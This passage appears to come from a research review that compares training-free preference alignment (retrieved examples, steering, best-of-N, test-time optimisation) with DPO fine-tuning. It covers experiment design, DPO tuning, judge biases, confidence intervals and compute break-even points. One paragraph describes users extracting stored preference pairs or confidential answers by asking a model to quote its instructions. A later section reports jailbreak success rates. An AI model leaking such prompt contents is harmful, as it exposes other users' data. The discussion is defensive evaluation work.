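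Tests with real users also favour training. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants strongly preferred two fine-tuned models to the base model. When the prompt included details about the participant, they chose the model less often than the generic version. These details were background information or a summary of the user, so the result doesn't directly test preference pairs. No published study appears to have gradually increased the number of preference pairs in a prompt and compared each result with DPO on the same pairs.

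### Poor matches, long prompts and leaks

A nearest-neighbour search always returns k texts, even when nothing in the database is relevant. It ranks them by similarity of meaning, which doesn't guarantee that a preference carries over. A question about a child's dose of a medicine may retrieve an answer that people preferred for adults. Zhao and colleagues found that mismatched examples can be much worse than none. Llama 3.1 scored 7.8 with six well-matched examples and 6.3 with none, but only 2.1 when they kept all the text and moved each answer to the next question. A developer should set a maximum distance and leave the prompt without examples when no stored text is close enough.

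Long prompts take more time and memory to process. Four chosen and four rejected answers of 300 tokens each add 2,400 tokens to every question. If every prompt begins with the same examples, the system can process them once and store the result. However, the examples are then no longer weighted by question. Song and colleagues found that fixed examples did about as well as randomly chosen ones, but not as well as retrieved ones. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) uses the examples only for the first part of an answer, then drops them, and reports results comparable to fine-tuning.

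The stored pairs can also leak, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt. A user might extract another person's question or a confidential answer by asking the model to quote its instructions. Rejected answers can leak too, and they may contain material the developer wants to keep from users. Halloran tested neither leakage nor attacks by someone who knows the stored pairs, and lists such attacks as future work. The developer should remove personal details from the pairs before building the databases, and should limit the search to texts the current user is allowed to read. An instruction to keep the examples secret is not enough, because the model may not follow it.

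## Testing reweighting against fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly tested training-free methods with all preference pairs weighted equally. When they have tested other weights, they have mostly done so in new training runs. To find out whether reweighting can replace fine-tuning, a developer has to compare the two in one experiment, using the same starting model, preference pairs and test prompts.

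The closest published experiment tested DSPA, the steering method that adapts to each prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with the untouched model, an instruction placed before the prompt, and DPO, but they did not test new weights on the preference data. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning methods such as DPO.

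### Five arms

The experiment needs five arms, and the fifth contains two fine-tuned models. The win rates in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Arm | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | 40% |
| Untouched model with a good prompt | 46% |
| Training-free method, equal weights | 50% |
| Training-free method, new weights | 53% |
| Fine-tuning, equal weights | 56% |
| Fine-tuning, new weights | 58% |

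Replacing equal weights with the new ones adds 3 points without training and 2 points with it. Fine-tuning scores 5 points higher than the training-free method when both use the new weights, and 6 points higher when both use equal weights. The training-free method with the new weights scores 13 points above the untouched model, but it gains 10 of those points with equal weights, and a prompt alone gains 6. A developer who compared only the reweighted method with the untouched model might therefore credit the weights with all 13 points.

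Another useful check is to shuffle the new weights randomly among the pairs. The shuffled weights have the same effective sample size but carry no information about the pairs, so they should not produce the same gain.

The prompt arm matters because a good prompt is often hard to beat. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting worked better than steering overall, and adding examples to the prompt improved it further. Steering could match or beat prompting for the broadest instructions, but did much worse than prompting as they became more specific. The developer should therefore put as much effort into the prompt as into tuning the steering strength.

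### How well DPO is tuned

A poorly tuned DPO run can make almost any alternative look good. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. They rated the results in Elo points, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

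Borrowing settings from another project is risky. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine settings on two preference datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback. For the two largest models, the best setting on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback. Reweighting the pairs also changes what the model learns from, so the developer should tune the equally weighted and reweighted runs separately, with the same number of trials for each. If the developer tunes only the reweighted run, its lead may come from the tuning.

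Validation loss is a poor guide to the best setting. Across the five model sizes, its rank correlation with the combined chat score was 0.18, and for the smallest model the setting with the lowest loss gave the worst chat score. To choose a setting, the developer therefore has to generate answers and judge them. The choice of test also matters: at 4 billion parameters, the chat tests favoured a learning rate of 0.0000004, while tests with fixed answers favoured one five times as high.

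A proper search takes a lot of computation but is manageable. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes one that tries seven values of β at a single learning rate, then four learning rates for each of the two best settings, for 15 runs in all. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. Stopping all 15 runs at that point and finishing only the best two would take about as much computation as six full runs. The stopped runs should follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run, since Mahadik and colleagues took their early scores from checkpoints of full runs.

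DPO isn't always so sensitive to its hyperparameters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing the learning rate and β made only modest differences. But the task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which leaves much less room for variation than open-ended answers do. Many researchers still skip the hyperparameter search. In *PLOT*, for example, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran DPO and three other baselines at their default settings.

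### The same pairs, and separate prompts for tuning

Methods given the same dataset may not be able to use it equally well. *Steer2Edit* (2026) compares an editing method with fine-tuning on the data that supplied the steering vectors, at similar training budgets. But fine-tuning used only the positive examples, while the steering vectors also used the negative ones. DPO would have been a closer match because it learns from both kinds of example. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering methods used two datasets, one to find the direction and one to set its strength, while the fine-tuning methods used only the second.

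Which method performs better can also depend on the number of pairs. On Qwen3-8B, DSPA beat DPO only with the small set of 250. A developer should run every arm at two or three sizes, including the full dataset, because a result from 250 pairs matters only to someone who has about that many.

Each arm also needs a strength setting, such as β or the size of a steering vector, which the developer must not choose using the test prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports AlpacaEval win rates for five settings of one method, ranging from 11.7% to 23.4%, against 15.1% for the starting model. The researchers selected the best setting by that same win rate. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, the best of five equally good settings would score about 1.6 points above their average by luck. The actual spread was much larger, so most of the difference between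 settings is probably real, but a fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate of the best setting's win rate.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) measures how much choosing settings on the test data inflates scores for methods that learn each user's preferences from comparisons. The score is the share of avoidable losses that a method removes, compared with choosing pairs at random. One method scored 22% with settings chosen on a development group and 32% with settings chosen on the test group. The paper gave this advantage only to the competing methods, and its own method still led, with 48% against at most 34%. A developer can do the same by tuning DPO's settings, but not the training-free method's, on the test prompts. If the training-free method still wins, unfair tuning can't explain the result.

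### What automated judges reward

Most of these studies use a language model to judge the answers, and such judges have biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Other pairs contained a short answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

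| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who read 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The order of the two answers had little effect on any judge's choices. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so a developer should repeat the test on the judge used in the experiment.

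Formatting bias is a particular problem for steering and reweighting, which can change an answer's style more easily than its content. Wedgwood and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation for DSPA's scores, because the steered Gemma models wrote slightly shorter AlpacaEval answers than the unsteered ones. They acknowledge that style might still explain the scores.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how much answer length can affect a comparison with fine-tuning. In its method, TPO, a frozen model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best and worst. The frozen model then explains why one is better and uses the explanation to write new answers. The paper compares TPO with DPO trained on pairs chosen by the same reward model, both starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On AlpacaEval 2, TPO's raw win rate was 40.5%, against 23.1% for DPO. After a correction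 for length, the win rates were 33.0% and 32.3%.

Soumik also tested ways to improve the judges. Asking them to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeating the comparison with the answers swapped, raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, and their gains could be due to chance. Swapping the answers can't remove a bias toward markdown, because the formatting stays with the answer, but the developer can strip the formatting from both answers before the judge reads them.

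A second judge also helps, but two judges can share a bias. Mahadik and colleagues found that two judges ranked DPO settings almost identically for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but disagreed on the smallest model (a correlation of −0.27).

Only human labels can reveal a shared bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. A small but consistent bias is enough, because with enough prompts it becomes statistically significant. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the corrected win rate is

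judge's rate on the main prompts + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled prompts)

Suppose the judge gives a method a win rate of 58% on 400 prompts. On another 100 prompts, the judge gives it 60% and people give it 53%. Subtracting that 7-point difference from 58% gives a corrected rate of 51%, which is close to a tie. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests a related correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. The correction reduced the bias for all six models examined, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

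The correction removes bias but doesn't make a poor judge informative. If the judge and the people disagree on 15 of the 100 prompts, the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.5 points, slightly smaller than the 5.0 from the human labels alone. If they disagree on 25, the standard error is 5.5, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between judge and people should be at least 0.4. The squared correlation is about 0.5 with 15 disagreements and 0.25 with 25.

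### An interval for a win rate

A win rate from a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for results that are either a win or a loss, gives a range of plausible values:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In Hosseini and colleagues' test on 100 Reddit posts, the win rates were 73.5% for Best-of-Nash and 62.9% for the untouched model. If every result is treated as a win or a loss, the intervals are 64% to 81% and 53% to 72%. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because the study counts a draw as half a win. The contextual steering study used 50 prompts per task, so a win rate of 50% would have an interval of about 13 points on either side. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling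 the results, for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Two overlapping intervals don't show that two arms are equally good. The arms answer the same prompts, so the developer should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose a steering method with equal weights and the same method with new weights each face the same reference answers on 400 prompts:

| | Equal weights win | Equal weights lose |
|---|---|---|
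| **New weights win** | 210 | 35 |
| **New weights lose** | 25 | 130 |

The win rates are 61.25% with new weights and 58.75% with equal ones, a difference of 2.5 points. Only the 60 prompts on which the results differ tell us anything about the weights. If b prompts favour the new weights and c favour the equal ones, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / √n

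This gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 6.3 points. The new weights may have helped, but the result is inconclusive. Treating the two sets of results as independent would widen the interval to between −4.3 and 9.3 points. The developer would need about 1,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points. Gains from reweighting are often about this size, so many published tests are too small to detect them.

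These intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Mahadik and colleagues trained each DPO setting with one random seed, and Wedgwood and colleagues averaged over three seeds for generating answers, not for training. If the scores of separately trained models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for their average is ±3.7 points with three runs and ±1.9 with five. A steering vector averaged over the full dataset has no training seed, but one built from a random sample of pairs should be rebuilt from several samples.

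Running more seeds can't make up for poor tuning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on control tasks rather than language models, results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. Searches also found strong settings well before the ranking of the algorithms stabilized, so a narrow win after a short search could easily reverse with more searching.

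### Tests beyond the target behaviour

New weights can improve the intended behaviour while damaging others, so every arm needs the same tests of those other behaviours. For safety, the developer should measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The TPO study did this for both TPO and DPO. TPO's answers to harmful prompts got a better average score from a reward model than DPO's, and its accuracy on XSTest was 90.4%, compared with 89.8% for DPO. Wedgwood and colleagues ran no dedicated safety tests on DSPA.

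Testing with only one type of attack is not enough. In the PLOT experiments, supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reduced the success rate of simple machine-written attacks from 31% to 15%. The success rate of an attack that searches for effective strings of tokens fell only from 47% to 42%. These are averages of three repeats, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.8 points.

To test the model on unfamiliar prompts, the developer should hold out whole subjects. If law is held out, no legal question should appear in the pairs or in the prompts used for tuning. A random split would test the model mainly on questions like those it has already seen. Training-free methods can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Hosseini and colleagues warn that selection may inherit the preference model's biases on prompts unlike its training data.

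Tests should also cover unfamiliar preferences. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines balances between helpfulness and length that training data rarely cover. Its method generates answers at several nearby, more familiar balances, then returns the one that best fits the original request. It won up to 69% of comparisons with a baseline that generated the same number of answers at the requested balance.

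Model size can also change the result. TPO helped models with 22 and 70 billion parameters, but the reward fell with each round of revision on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's weaker ability to follow instructions. A developer should therefore run the experiment on the model that users will get, not a smaller one.

Before running these tests, the developer should decide how large a decline is acceptable. If the limit is 2 points, an interval from −5 to +3 doesn't rule out a larger decline, even though it includes zero.

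### When training becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning has a large initial cost, while many training-free methods add a small cost to every answer. Training becomes cheaper after

n = ( cost of training − cost of setup ) / extra cost per answer

In DSPA's reported timings, a DPO run took 12 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), which is 48 GPU-hours or 172,800 GPU-seconds. Setting up DSPA took about 0.8 GPU-hours, or 2,880 GPU-seconds, a difference of 169,920 GPU-seconds. If we assume that steering adds 0.5 GPU-seconds to each answer, DPO uses less total compute after about 340,000 answers.

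| Extra time per answer | Answers before training is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0.05 GPU-seconds | 3.4 million |
| 0.5 GPU-seconds | 340,000 |
| 5 GPU-seconds | 34,000 |

The timings are rough, and Wedgwood and colleagues caution that the hardware and software differed. DPO took 60 times as much computing time as the setup, but they estimate that it needs only 3.2 times as many arithmetic operations. With a ratio of 3.2, the break-even point falls to about 240,000 answers. If tuning DPO takes as much computation as six full runs, the break-even point rises to about 2 million answers, not counting the computation for tuning the steering method.

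Repeated weight changes favour steering, which needs no training. If the developer changes the weights every month, fine-tuning needs another 172,800 GPU-seconds each time, while steering needs only a new average of the stored differences. Fine-tuning then uses less computation overall only if the model gives more than about 346,000 answers a month. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) derives a similar condition for models that are regularly retrained and redeployed. The frequency of updates cancels out, so only the training computation saved per update and the extra computation for answers before the next one matter.

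This formula leaves out memory use and limits on access to the model. Each full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, whereas a steering vector needs only a few kilobytes, plus the stored differences. Best-of-N sampling needs a reward model in memory alongside the language model. A developer who rents the model through an ordinary paid interface can't apply a steering vector, so the choice may be limited to prompts, answer selection or whatever fine-tuning the provider offers.

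Steering is also easy to undo, because the developer can switch the vector off for one user or one request. Fine-tuning is reversible too if the developer keeps the old model, but going back means loading different parameters. A small LoRA adapter makes switching back easier.

### Comparisons at equal total computation

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared answer-time alignment with preference fine-tuning at equal total computation, though some estimate how much computation each uses. The TPO paper estimates that DPO training took 72,840 petaFLOPs, where one petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations, while TPO takes about 9.3 for each query. At that rate, TPO's total passes that of training after about 7,800 queries, which a busy service could handle in minutes. The paper presents TPO's computation as a tiny fraction of training's, which is true only for a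 single query. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) introduces a more elaborate method that takes 11.78 petaFLOPs per query, which lowers the break-even point to about 6,200 queries.

For image generation, *HyperAlign* (2026) gives a more complete calculation, adding training time to the time needed for 1,000 prompts. Its trained method took 8.83 hours in total, including 8 hours of training, while two methods that do all their computation during generation took 66 and 83 hours. At those rates, the trained method took less total time after roughly 100 to 120 images. The comparison covers total time, not image quality for the same amount of time.

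Other studies match only part of the computation. Mao and colleagues gave both of their answer-time methods the same number of samples, which makes the comparison between those two fair but doesn't account for fine-tuning. Hosseini and colleagues compared the best of 64 answers with a single answer from DPO, so they didn't match the computation either.

To match total compute, the developer must estimate how many prompts the model will answer before its weights next change. Suppose fine-tuning takes 170,000 GPU-seconds more than setting up best-of-N sampling, and generating one answer takes 1 GPU-second. If the model will answer 10,000 prompts, the same compute allows 17 extra samples per prompt, so it is fair to compare one answer from the fine-tuned model with the best of 18 from the frozen one. With 100,000 prompts, it allows only one extra sample each, and with a million it allows none.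 Scoring the candidates also takes compute, which reduces these numbers further. The developer should test several values of N and compare each with fine-tuning at the number of prompts for which the two methods use equal total compute.
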